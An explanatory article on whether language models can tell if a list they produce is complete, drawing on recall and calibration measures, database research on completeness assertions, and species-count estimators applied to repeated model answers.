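# Whether language models know that a list they give is complete

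## What it means for a list to be complete, and for a model to know it

An enumerative question asks for every item that meets a condition, such as "Which countries and territories share a land border with Brazil?" Other examples are questions that ask for every drug a regulator approved in a given year, or every court ruling that cites a given statute. People now put such questions to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The resulting lists can leave out true items (omission) or include items that don't belong (fabrication). A reader can find fabrications by looking up each listed item, but this doesn't reveal omissions. Because readers also tend to assume that a list is complete, it matters whether a model can tell how complete its list is.

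Brazil has ten neighbours: Argentina, Bolivia, Colombia, French Guiana, Guyana, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela. Suppose a model lists eight: Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela. Seven are right, but Chile is a fabrication, a term that covers both invented items and real ones that don't belong on the list. French Guiana, Guyana and Suriname are omissions.

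Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, here 7/8, or 0.875. Recall is the share of all correct items that are on the list, here 7/10, or 0.70. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.875 × 0.70 / (0.875 + 0.70) = 0.78

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a model cannot get a high F1 by naming one safe item or by naming every country. But F1 does not show which kind of error a list contains. A list with all ten neighbours and six wrong countries leaves nothing out, yet its F1 is 0.77, almost the same as that of the list above.

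Completeness is a yes-or-no property. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines a database of facts as complete for a question exactly when its recall is 1, meaning that it contains every true answer. A complete list may still contain fabrications. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a set of 900 web research tasks for AI agents, therefore has a stricter category, "fully correct", for answers that contain every correct item and nothing else.

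All these measures assume that there is a true set to compare a list with. Razniewski and colleagues define an ideal database that holds every true statement about its subject, but they concede that for some subjects no such database exists. For example, Albert Einstein's hobbies included the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count. Even a list of Brazil's neighbors can be ambiguous. French Guiana is part of France, so someone who asks only for "countries" could expect France on the list, or nine names instead of ten.

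Answer keys can also have gaps. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) collects 9,045 questions with three to ten answers each, such as which Bruno Mars songs earned a particular award nomination for choreography that he devised and performed. It checks the completeness of each answer against a single Wikipedia table, so a true item missing from the table would count as a fabrication. The paper's audit of 481 questions found errors in 1.7%, which is small compared with the models' errors. On questions that ask for a plain list, GPT-5.4, the best model without extended reasoning, had an average F1 of 44.5%.

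### Confidence in single items

A model can give each item a probability of being correct, called item-level confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are true. To check it, a researcher groups many items by the model's stated confidence and counts how many in each group are correct. The table shows invented results for two models.

| Stated confidence | Observed accuracy, model A | Observed accuracy, model B |
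|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, compared whether models of an early generation were calibrated or overconfident. They asked each model to propose an answer and then give the probability that the answer was true, which they called P(True).

Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a model can meet it by giving every item a probability equal to its overall accuracy. The Brier score also measures how well the probabilities separate right items from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between each item's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the item is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25.

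The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared errors over both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles the scale compared with counting only one. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, despite being perfectly calibrated.

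Now suppose that the model gives each of its eight neighbours of Brazil a confidence of 0.875. Seven of the eight are right, so the calibration is perfect, and the Brier score is 0.109. A better-informed model might give six of the items a confidence of 1, and 0.5 to Venezuela and Chile. Its calibration would also be perfect, and its Brier score would fall to 0.0625. (Eight items are far too few to establish calibration in practice, but the arithmetic is the same for eight thousand.)

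Neither calculation involves Guyana, Suriname or French Guiana. The recall would be 1 if Brazil had only the seven neighbours that the model got right and 0.10 if it had seventy, but the confidences, the calibration and the Brier score would be the same in both cases. The eight confidences add up to 7, which is an estimate of how many listed items are correct, and dividing this by the length of the list gives the expected precision. Recall requires dividing by the total number of true items, listed or not, which can't be estimated from the item-level confidences.

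Research on questions with several right answers does not necessarily test whether a model knows its list is complete. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. The model gives one answer to each question, and the researchers score its confidence in that answer. A model could score perfectly without being able to name the other right answers.

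### Confidence in the whole list

A completeness estimate gives either the probability that nothing is missing from a list or the list's expected recall. A model knows how complete its lists are, in a sense that researchers can test, if its estimates are calibrated and differ between more and less complete lists. Calibration means, for example, that about 55% of the lists to which the model gives a 55% chance of being complete are complete.

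The probability that nothing is missing is easiest to derive when the candidates form a closed pool. Suppose that a council has 40 members and that a model lists ten who voted against a budget. Assume that all ten are right. Any missing name must then belong to one of the other 30 members. Suppose that each of these has a 2% chance of having voted against, independently of the rest. Each is correctly absent from the list with probability 0.98, and the list is complete only if all 30 are:

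0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

This is the standard rule for databases whose entries carry probabilities. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Friedman and Van den Broeck, 2019) writes it as a product, with a factor of *p* for every fact that is present and 1 − *p* for every fact that is absent. The expected number of missing names is simpler because probabilities add, so it is 30 × 0.02 = 0.6. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (Grohe and Lindner, 2018) gives the general form, in which the expected number of true facts is the sum of their probabilities.

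Thus, even if the model is 98% sure of each exclusion, there is still a 45% chance that the list is missing at least one name. The expected recall in this example is about 0.95, because the list is usually either complete or short by one name. That figure and the 55% chance of completeness follow from the same beliefs but would give a reader quite different impressions. Recall is probably more useful to someone who wants the general picture of the vote, but someone who must notify every opponent of the budget needs the chance of completeness.

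The chance that the list is complete also depends on whether the votes are independent, and council members from one party tend to vote together. If the 30 always voted as a bloc, the list would be complete with probability 98%, and in the remaining 2% of cases it would miss all 30 names. If at most one of the 30 could have voted against, the chance of completeness would be 40%. The expected number of missing names is 0.6 either way. So even with a closed pool and a correct probability for every candidate, the chance of completeness could be anywhere from 40% to 98% unless the model also accounts for how the candidates' votes are related.

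For many questions, such as which novels have a lighthouse keeper in them, nobody holds a full list of answers. A model that has listed a dozen such novels has not named the candidates it might have missed, so it cannot give each one a probability of belonging on the list, and it has no count of them. When these probabilities are small and the candidates are independent, the chance that the list is complete depends almost entirely on the sum of the probabilities. Thirty candidates at 2% and 3,000 candidates at 0.02% both give 0.6 expected omissions and a 55% chance of completeness, while 3,000 candidates at 2% give 60 expected omissions and practically no chance of completeness. To judge whether its list is complete, the model therefore needs to estimate how quickly the probabilities fall as the candidates become more obscure, but it has not considered those candidates.

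Grohe and Lindner prove that if the candidates in an unlimited pool are independent and the true set is finite, the candidates' probabilities must have a finite sum. Giving every conceivable candidate a probability of 2%, or any other fixed positive minimum, would therefore imply infinitely many true items.

Large finite pools also cause trouble. Friedman and Van den Broeck consider a database of 500 people and ask whether any scientist lives in Springfield, when no person on record is known to be both. If every unrecorded fact may have some modest probability, the upper bound on the probability that one does is 1 minus 10^−191, which is useless. The bound drops to 0.96 when they add two rough totals, that at most 5% of the people are scientists and at most 0.5% live in Springfield. That is still loose, but it suggests that a completeness estimate needs some knowledge of the overall number,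 because doubts about individual candidates otherwise quickly add up to near-certainty that something is missing.

### Why items go missing

A model can omit an item because it never learned it, because it learned the item but did not produce it, or because it stopped before the list was done. Someone who has the true set can partly tell these causes apart. If the model leaves Suriname off a list of countries that border Brazil, that person can ask it whether Suriname borders Brazil. A "yes" suggests it had learned the fact, provided it answers "no" for Ecuador, which does not border Brazil. If the model adds Suriname when simply asked for more names, it had probably stopped early.

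Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the Wikipedia page that held the answer, to test how much of the problem comes from missing facts. F1 rose by 34 to 65 percentage points, with Claude Opus 4.6 going from 34.6% to 84.7%. The models could evidently assemble a list from facts they were given, though not perfectly. The experiment does not distinguish facts a model never learned from facts it failed to recall, since the page supplies both.

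Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 single facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then having it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They tested recall with four questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they could not recall 25–33% of them. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on one of the two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. With reasoning, the models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that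 they could not recall directly, which is hard to explain if the facts were never stored.

These questions had one answer each, and models may well do worse on lists. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble with questions that reverse the order of the source text, although they recognised the right answer just as well in a multiple-choice test. Questions that ask for a list often reverse the order in this way. An article on Suriname will mention its border with Brazil, but a question about Brazil's neighbours starts from Brazil. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports more extreme cases of a model failing to produce an answer it can recognise. On some questions, the model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but did not produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

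A model that stops early, by contrast, may have been about to produce the missing item. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) traced what happens inside models as they list items such as the cities of a country. The model first raises the probability of all the answers, then lowers the probability of those it has already given. On this account, an item that the model knows but hasn't yet given remains a candidate at each step until the list ends.

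Nothing in that process checks that the list is finished. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model listing items from a document has no principled way to decide whether it has finished unless it is first given a structure to work through, even with unlimited room for output. With long lists, the model may also cut its output short. Agents that search the web must also decide when to stop, and Gupta and colleagues describe the difficulty as telling "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist".

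### All that the model knows and all that exist

A model can list everything it knows and still leave out much of what exists. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, studied only whether models can list everything they know. They trained models on the diary entries of invented people, then asked for all of one person's entries and nothing else. Large enough models, given enough training data, mostly returned the right number of entries, while small ones returned a seemingly random number. Every entry that existed was in the training data, so in this experiment a list of everything the model knew was also a list of everything there was. For questions about the real world, those two lists usually differ, if only because the world changes after training ends.

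Kadavath and colleagues draw a related distinction. P(True), the probability that a given answer is correct, concerns the world. They also trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model itself will answer a question correctly. If a question asks for a list and a correct answer means the entire set and nothing else, P(IK) would be close to an estimate of completeness, although it would also fall as the risk of made-up items rose. Kadavath and colleagues did not apply P(IK) to lists, and their models' estimates of it were poorly calibrated on kinds of task they had not been trained to predict it on.

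A model that had read about only seven of Brazil's neighbours could list those seven, judge correctly that it had nothing to add, and still have a recall of 0.70. If it had also read that Brazil borders every country in South America except Chile and Ecuador, it could tell that the list was too short, even though that fact names none of the missing neighbours.

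## How databases record which of their answers are complete

"Brazil borders every South American country except Chile and Ecuador" is a statement about the whole list of Brazil's neighbours. Since the 1970s, database researchers have studied how to record such facts and what follows from them. They need these facts because a table doesn't show whether rows are missing. A table of Nobel laureates in physics that lacks three of them looks just like a complete table of a slightly smaller group.

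Razniewski's *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) gives an invented example of a school administrator who finds that the number of middle-school pupils with an A in maths has dropped by 37% in a year. The pupils did as well as ever, but their results had not yet reached the central database. The example grew out of work with the school department of the Italian province of Bolzano, where some schools usually send in their data late. Nobody can detect such a gap from the data alone. They need either a fuller source to compare with, which they would then use instead, or a separate record of which parts of the database are complete.

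### Closed and open worlds

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two ways to interpret a statement's absence from a database. The closed-world assumption treats the statement as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown.

The survey by Razniewski and colleagues illustrates the difference with a small knowledge base, a collection of statements that each link a subject to a value through a relation, such as "Marie Curie, citizen of, Poland". It lists no other citizenship for Curie, although she was also a citizen of Russia and France. If someone asks whether Curie was a French citizen, the answer under the closed-world assumption is "no", which is wrong. Under the open-world assumption it is "unknown", which is safe but not very helpful. The answer would also be "unknown" for Australia, where "no" is correct, because a knowledge base that contains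 only positive statements never yields "no" under the open-world assumption.

The choice also affects questions that ask for a list. Reiter's example has four teachers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that *a* teaches A and B, *b* teaches B, and *c* teaches C. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer to "Who does not teach B?" is *c* and *d*. Under the open-world assumption, the list is empty, because no entry rules out that *c* or *d* teaches B. To get the two names, someone would have to enter the negative facts as well. There are eight negative facts and four positive ones, and the imbalance is far greater in a realistic database.

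Reiter thought the closed-world assumption was reasonable for most applications. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, there is no such flight. But he stressed that the assumption requires total knowledge of the subject. If nobody knew whether *a* teaches C, leaving this out of the database would imply that it is false.

The closed-world assumption can produce a contradiction when knowledge is partial. Suppose a database records that *a* or *b* has some property, but not which of them. It contains no proof for either one, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record. Anyone who knows that a list is missing one of two names, but not which, is in the same position. Reiter proved that this problem cannot arise in a consistent database that contains only plain facts and simple if–then rules, but such a database cannot record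 "*a* or *b*".

Most collections of facts are complete in some areas and not in others. A partial-closed-world assumption treats the complete areas as closed and the rest as open. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* gives the example of a telephone table assumed to hold every number belonging to a member of the computer science department. If the table lists only one number for a member of that department, that person has no second number, but a member of another department may have one that the table doesn't list.

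### Recording what is complete

Amihai Motro's *Integrity = Validity + Completeness* (1989) was the first formal treatment of this middle ground. It defines an answer as valid if everything in it is true, and as complete if it includes every true item that the query asks for. An answer with both properties has integrity. Validity corresponds to a precision of 1 and completeness to a recall of 1. Motro also showed how to infer that one answer is complete from other answers known to be complete.

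In *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, Levy (1996) asked when a database with missing rows still gives a complete answer to a particular question. For example, a staff directory that lacks half the company can still list everyone in the Paris office if all the missing people work elsewhere. Levy proved that an answer is certain to be complete exactly when no new rows added to the possibly incomplete parts of the database could change it.

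The survey by Razniewski and colleagues states these ideas for knowledge bases. Let *K* be the knowledge base that someone has and *K*ⁱ its hypothetical ideal counterpart, which has no gaps. A selection condition σ picks out statements by a pattern. The pattern (Marie Curie, won award, \*), where the asterisk stands for any value, selects all of Curie's awards. *K* is complete for σ if it gives the same result as the ideal knowledge base:

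σ(*K*) = σ(*K*ⁱ)

A completeness assertion is a recorded statement that this equation holds for some σ. No one needs to have *K*ⁱ to make one. For example, an editor who has just copied all of Curie's awards from an authoritative biography can make one on that basis.

A cardinality assertion gives the number of items in the ideal result, |σ(*K*ⁱ)| = *n*. The survey's example is that Curie received 37 awards in total. The knowledge base lists two, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal, so its recall for her awards is

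2 / 37 ≈ 5.4%

The count shows that 35 awards are missing but not which ones. Her Nobel Prize in Chemistry is one of them. If the knowledge base listed 37 awards, the same assertion would show that the list is complete. Conversely, an assertion that a list is complete implies how many items there are and that anything not listed does not belong. The example lists eight people whom Curie advised. If that list is complete, she advised eight people, and Louis de Broglie was not one of them.

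This arithmetic works only if every recorded item is true, which the survey assumes. The list of eight supposed neighbours of Brazil wrongly included Chile, so dividing eight by the true count of ten gives 0.80, when the recall is 0.70. A list of exactly the right length can still be incomplete, because each false item in it means a true one is missing.

People already publish both kinds of assertion. *Identifying the Extent of Completeness of Query Answers over Partially Complete Databases* (Razniewski, Korn and colleagues, 2015) found that about 500 Wikipedia pages used a standard template to mark a list as complete and that about 5,000 said so in ordinary words. Wikipedia had such a statement for the cities of Bulgaria but not for those of France, so a reader could have some assurance only when counting the Bulgarian cities. That assurance depends on how reliable the editor who wrote the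 statement was.

An assertion that a list is complete can also become outdated. Some researchers therefore attach a date to each assertion, as in "Nobel laureates are complete until 2023". How quickly an assertion goes out of date depends on the subject. A list of Einstein's own publications that was complete in 2018 is probably still complete, while a list of books about him from the same year is not.

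### From two tables to one answer

Many questions combine several tables, and an assertion about one of them may not be enough. Razniewski's thesis works through a school with two students, John and Mary, and a teacher, Bob. One table lists the students, and another lists people with their gender. Two of the five true facts are missing from the database:

| Table | True fact | Recorded? |
|---|---|---|
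| Students | John is a student | Yes |
| Students | Mary is a student | No |
| People | John is male | Yes |
| People | Mary is female | Yes |
| People | Bob is male | No |

Neither table is complete, but the people table includes every student, and the student table includes every male student.

If someone asks for all male students, the database looks for names that are in the student table and listed as male in the people table, and it returns only John. This answer is complete, although both tables have gaps. The assertions guarantee that every male student in the real world has a row in the student table and a row in the people table that gives his gender, so the query must return his name.

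The argument fails if the question is instead which students there are and what gender each has. The people table still has a row for every student, but the assertion about the student table covers only males, so a female student could be missing from it. Mary is missing, so the database returns only John, while the right answer is John and Mary. Someone who saw only the two tables could not discover this, since Mary's row in the people table looks exactly like that of a woman who is not a student.

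Razniewski gives a general rule that a query's answer is complete if each table contains every row that could contribute to it, given the conditions that the query places on the other tables. This condition is also necessary if the number of times each result occurs matters, but not if the query asks only for distinct values. For example, if John and Mary are both in class 3a and the database lacks Mary, a query for the distinct names of all classes still returns 3a, which is the whole answer.

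How quickly a computer can check whether a set of assertions guarantees a complete answer depends on the query and the assertions. When repeated results count, the check takes polynomial time if the query uses each table only once and the assertions contain no comparisons, such as "longer than 100 km". If the query uses the same table more than once, the problem becomes NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. These running times are measured against the length of the query and the assertions, not the amount of data.

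An answer may also be partly complete. In an example from Razniewski, Korn and colleagues, a network operator wants to see, on a Thursday, that week's warnings from all devices that a hardware team is repairing. The database has every warning from Monday and Wednesday, but perhaps not all of Tuesday's. It also has a complete list of the repair teams, and a list of devices under repair that is complete for teams A, B and C. The query returns three warnings, one each from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday.

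The list of teams is complete and includes only two hardware teams, A and B. The list of devices is complete for both teams. The answer is therefore complete for Monday and Wednesday. The Tuesday warning is real, but there may have been others that day. Earlier methods would have reported only that the answer as a whole was not complete, which is true but much less informative for the operator.

### Predicting completeness from weak signals

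All these inferences start from assertions of completeness that somebody has to make, and nobody has made them for most of a large knowledge base. Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues (*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases*, 2016) note that Wikidata, a volunteer-edited knowledge base, gave a father for only 2% of the people in it. They tried to predict from a knowledge base's contents whether it had all the values for a given subject and relation, such as all of Barack Obama's children.

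Apart from assuming that everything is complete, the simplest signal of completeness is the partial completeness assumption, which says that if the knowledge base has at least one value for a subject and relation, it has them all. A list of someone's children therefore counts as complete once it contains one child, while an empty list is treated as possibly incomplete. The assumption is always right for relations that allow only one value, such as place of birth. For other relations it can fail badly, since it would accept a list with only one of Obama's two daughters. *But What Do We Actually Know?* (Razniewski, Suchanek and Nutt, 2016) reports a manual check of the knowledge base YAGO in which the assumption held for 90% of subjects for where a person works, but had a precision of only about 27% for children.

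A related signal requires a higher number of values, for example two for parents. The other signals use information from outside the list itself:

- **No recent change:** the list is the same in an old and a new version of the knowledge base, which suggests that editors have run out of items to add.
- **Popularity:** the subject is among the 5% with the most recorded facts, so its lists have probably had more attention.
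- **Class:** the subject belongs to a group for which the answer is known. Living people have no place of death, so an empty entry is complete.
- **Star pattern:** the knowledge base has values for certain other relations of the same subject. If it records that someone won a Nobel Prize, it probably also records where that person studied.

Most of these signals are of limited use on their own. In YAGO, predictions of completeness based on popularity were often right, but they identified at most 3% of the complete lists for any relation, because few subjects are popular. Those based on an absence of change identified 5–8% of them for most relations.

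Galárraga and colleagues therefore combined the signals with AMIE, a program that searches a knowledge base for if–then rules. They added the signals to the knowledge base as ordinary facts, along with examples of complete and incomplete lists. AMIE starts with a rule that has no conditions, such as "the list of children is complete", and adds conditions one at a time. It might first require that the subject is a person, then that the subject is not an adult. The resulting rule is sensible because hardly any minors have children. A rule's confidence is the share of the labelled examples it covers that it gets right. To judge a new list, the method looks for a rule that predicts completeness and checks that no rule with higher confidence predicts the opposite.

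AMIE also found the rules that a film with a recorded producer has all its directors recorded, and that a person with fewer than two recorded parents has an incomplete list of parents.

The researchers could label some relations by logic alone, such as place of birth, because everyone has exactly one. For most of the others, they paid crowd workers to search for missing values. Three workers checked each list against the first four web pages returned by a search engine, and the researchers kept only the unanimous verdicts, which were 55% of the total. In these cases, "complete" therefore means that three people found nothing more on four pages. The unanimous cases were probably also easier than the rest.

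The table shows the results for ten relations in YAGO. F1 here scores predictions of whether a list is complete, so its precision and recall count whole lists, not individual items.

| Relation | F1 if every list counts as complete | F1 of the combined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 1% | 100% |
| Citizenship | 4% | 100% |
| Place of birth | 28% | 100% |
| Directors of a film | 40% | 100% |
| Gender | 78% | 100% |
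| Place of death | 60% | 96% |
| Flight connections of an airport | 87% | 89% |
| Places a person graduated from | 89% | 87% |
| Children | 71% | 78% |
| Spouses | 55% | 46% |

The combined rules did very well on six relations and poorly on current and past spouses. They marked every complete list of spouses as complete, but only 29% of the lists they marked were complete. On Wikidata, the F1 for spouses was 55%. Galárraga and colleagues remark that even a person could hardly guess whether someone is married or has children. The later survey by Razniewski and colleagues gives 90–100% for every relation except spouses, but the original figures for children, graduation and flight connections are below 90%.

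The comparison with the middle column matters more than the failure on spouses. For flights and graduation, the rules did about as well as calling every list complete, which is what AMIE learned to do. The test set had at most about 40 subjects per relation, so differences of a few points mean little. The large gains came from relations where the number of values is nearly always the same, such as two parents or one place of birth, or where membership of a class determines whether the list is complete, as with living people and place of death. In those cases the rules mostly reflected a number of values that holds for everyone. The signals added little where the number of true items varies by subject, as it does for most questions that ask for a list.

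Researchers can sometimes discover from incomplete data which relations everyone must have. One method in the survey compares the share of subjects with a recorded value across different groups. If every woman had a spouse and the gaps were random, the share of women with a recorded spouse should be about the same among actresses and royal consorts. It is much higher among royal consorts, so marriage is not universal. This method reached 80% precision at 40% recall, but it can only detect when a list that should have an entry is empty. To estimate how many items a longer list lacks, some researchers have borrowed methods that ecologists use to count fish from repeated catches, and others have looked for clues in how a text phrases a list.

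### Sets without a clear boundary

All of this assumes an ideal knowledge base, and there is none for Einstein's hobbies. The survey finds the same difficulty with more ordinary sets. The set of scientists might include everyone with a doctorate or only people employed by a research institution, and either rule would give an odd result for a freelancer who makes an important discovery. The number of islands in a country depends on whether islets and rocks count. The set of official languages is also less clear than it seems, because some languages in India are official only in certain regions.

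This objection applies even to the example of Curie's awards. The survey raises the question of whether a school prize counts as an award, and whether someone who turns an award down has still won it. The figures of 37 awards and 5.4% recall are correct only under some answers to these questions. If completeness has no definite meaning for a set, a claim to have listed the whole set is neither true nor false, so nobody can test whether a stated confidence in the claim is calibrated.

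The usual reply is to restrict the claim to a set that someone can verify. Razniewski, Suchanek and Nutt suggest replacing a country's "points of interest" with the points of interest that Tripadvisor recommends. The survey considers hobbies pursued in a registered association, or mountains above 1,000 metres. Restricting the set keeps the definition usable, and many useful sets don't need it, including the members of the United Nations and the universities in a country that can award doctorates.

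Restricting a list to a narrower set changes the question it answers. A traveller who wants to know what is worth seeing in Rome may not care whether a list matches Tripadvisor's, and a complete list of Einstein's club memberships could omit that he played the violin. The restriction works best when the person asking accepts the narrower set, so whoever claims completeness should state which set the claim covers.

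Another option is to compare a knowledge base with something else instead of measuring absolute recall, which requires an ideal set. Recoin, an extension for Wikidata, compares each entry with others of its class, such as Paris with other capitals, and adds a traffic-light indicator based on which common properties the entry lacks. An entry can therefore look good merely because the others are worse. Recoin also checks only whether a property has any value, so an entry for Einstein that lists one of his awards scores the same as one that lists them all.

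### What carries over to language models

The definitions of recall and completeness also apply to a language model's list, but most of the methods for establishing them do not, because a model has no counterpart of *K*. A query to a knowledge base returns every matching row, and an assertion can refer to that fixed set of rows. A model generates a new list for each question, and the result depends on the wording. Calderon and colleagues found that models failed to recall many facts that they had evidently stored. So even proof that a model had stored every item of some kind would not show that a particular list contained them all.

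Models also lack the metadata. A model may have read Wikipedia's statement that a list of Bulgarian cities is complete, but that statement applies to the list on the page, and the model's version may be shorter. A reader who takes the model's version to be complete is making the closed-world assumption. The assumption is safe for an airline's timetable because the airline decides which of its flights exist and records them all. No one decides which novels have a lighthouse keeper and records them all, so a model's list of those novels lacks that guarantee.

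The rule for combining tables applies to language models, at least as a warning. To list the physicists born in Warsaw, a model has to recall both who the physicists are and where they were born. If it has gaps in either kind of knowledge, its list can be incomplete.

Counts are probably the most useful part of the database approach for a model, because a model can learn a total from one sentence without learning the items. Razniewski and colleagues tried this informally in their survey with an early version of ChatGPT. When told that Wikidata lists two children for Barack Obama, it confirmed that there were no others. When told that Wikidata lists 75 scholarly articles by Einstein, it replied that the list was incomplete and put the total at about 300, which implies a recall of 25%. Both answers were right, but they concern two very famous people. Razniewski and colleagues warn that models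 make things up, especially about obscure subjects. A fabricated total would give a false estimate of recall, and it would be hard to catch because models often give totals without a source, while database editors can check who made an assertion.

A model can also be given an assertion of completeness and reason from it. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests this with sets of facts and rules about invented situations, such as the deployment of a cloud service. The model must say whether a further statement is true, false or unknown. Each situation has an open-world, a closed-world and a locally closed version, which differ only in the lines that state the assumption and name the complete relations. In one example, the statement does not follow from the facts, so the correct answer under the open-world assumption is "unknown". A model that gives the same answer to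 the open-world and closed-world versions of that example must have ignored the assumption.

Real documents seldom state their coverage so formally. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) therefore tests whether models can infer from ordinary language that a source covers a question fully enough to justify a "no". One part uses synthetic examples that keep the question and the facts fixed while varying the described coverage, and another uses real documents. Both benchmarks give the model the facts, so they measure whether it can use information about a text's completeness. A model that answers from memory would first have to work out how complete its memory is.

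## Estimating the number of missing items from repeated samples

A model that answers the same question several times will usually give somewhat different lists, and the overlap between them is evidence of how much they all leave out. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Database researchers have applied the ecologists' formulas to lists compiled by people, and others have recently applied them to language models. A program can count the repeated items, so the method does not depend on the model's assessment of its own list.

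### From marked fish to items seen once

Suppose that a biologist catches 50 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. A few days later, the biologist catches 40 fish and finds marks on 10 of them. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, then probably about a quarter of all the fish in the pond are. There are 50 marked fish, so the pond holds about 200:

50 × 40 / 10 = 200

This method is called mark and recapture, or capture-recapture, and the formula is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. The two catches contain 80 different fish, so about 120 were never caught. The same arithmetic works for two lists of names, where a name on both lists corresponds to a marked fish in the second catch.

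*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) uses a modern form of the method to estimate deaths in Gaza and gives four conditions for the simple version. The population must not change between catches, every individual must be equally easy to catch, the catches must be independent, and nobody may misidentify an individual. The estimate is too low if some fish are easier to catch than others, because the same ones tend to turn up twice, and too high if marks wash off.

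With more than two samples, the number of items that appear only once becomes useful. The Good–Turing estimator is based on this number. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to a 1953 report by I. J. Good on his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of outcomes that a sample has not yet shown. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, illustrate missing mass with an urn of coloured balls, where it is the probability that the next ball has a colour nobody has drawn yet. If *f*₁ is the number of colours drawn exactly once and *n* is the number of draws, then

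missing mass ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

To see why, suppose we remove one of the *n* draws at random. Its colour is absent from the other draws only if it came up exactly once, which has probability *f*₁/*n*. The chance that the next draw will be a new colour should be nearly the same. Lee and Böhme put the average bias at no more than 2/(*n* + 1). The error of any single estimate is usually larger and shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

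Now suppose that someone asks a model ten times, in separate conversations, which novels have a lighthouse keeper in them. The ten lists contain 60 mentions of 14 different novels. Three novels are on all ten lists, two are on nine, three are on two, and six are on only one. The estimated missing mass is 6/60, or 0.10, so about one in ten further mentions should be of a novel that is on none of the lists. The simplest way to turn this into a number of novels is to divide the 14 by the share of the probability that they cover:

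14 / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 15.6

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a different formula in 1984, which uses the number of items seen once and the number seen twice, *f*₂:

14 + *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂) = 14 + 36/6 = 20

The two results differ because the first formula assumes that all items are equally likely. Both formulas assign 10% of the probability to unseen novels. If there were 1.6 unseen novels, each would account for about 6.4% of mentions and have a 2% chance of not appearing in 60 mentions. If there were six, each would account for 1.7% and have a 36% chance of not appearing. The second case is much more believable, given that six novels came up just once.

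Chao's figure is a lower bound. The 10% could also belong to sixty novels with 0.17% each, and with 60 mentions we could hardly tell that case from one with six novels. *Getting It All from the Crowd* (Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues, 2012) cites Good's view that one can usually estimate "only an appropriate lower bound", because there may be a great many extremely rare species.

Both calculations treat the 60 mentions as separate draws, but a model rarely names the same novel twice in one list. A method called the jackknife treats each list as a unit instead. It leaves out one list at a time and measures how many novels disappear from the total, which for ten lists gives

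14 + 6 × 9/10 = 19.4

This is close to Chao's figure. If there are 20 novels, the ten lists together have a recall of 0.70, while an average list, with six novels, has a recall of 0.30. (All of this assumes that the novels on the lists are real and do have a lighthouse keeper in them.)

### Lists made by crowds and by Wikidata's editors

Trushkowsky and colleagues tested such estimates on lists that people compiled. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, one cent for each item they named. The sets included the 50 US states, the then 192 members of the United Nations, and flavours of ice cream. The researchers mostly relied on a later formula of Chao's, known as Chao92, that allows for some items being more popular than others:

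(*D* + *f*₁ × γ²) / (1 − *f*₁/*n*)

Here *D* is the number of distinct items and γ measures how uneven the items' probabilities are. If all items are equally likely, γ is 0 and the formula reduces to the simple Good–Turing one. For the lighthouse novels, γ² is about 0.85 and the estimate is 21.

For the states, the estimates settled near 50 after 150 answers, although collecting all 50 names took an average of 225 answers. For the UN, the formula that assumes equal probabilities fell well short of 192. Chao's formulas came close on average, but they overshot in the middle of some runs.

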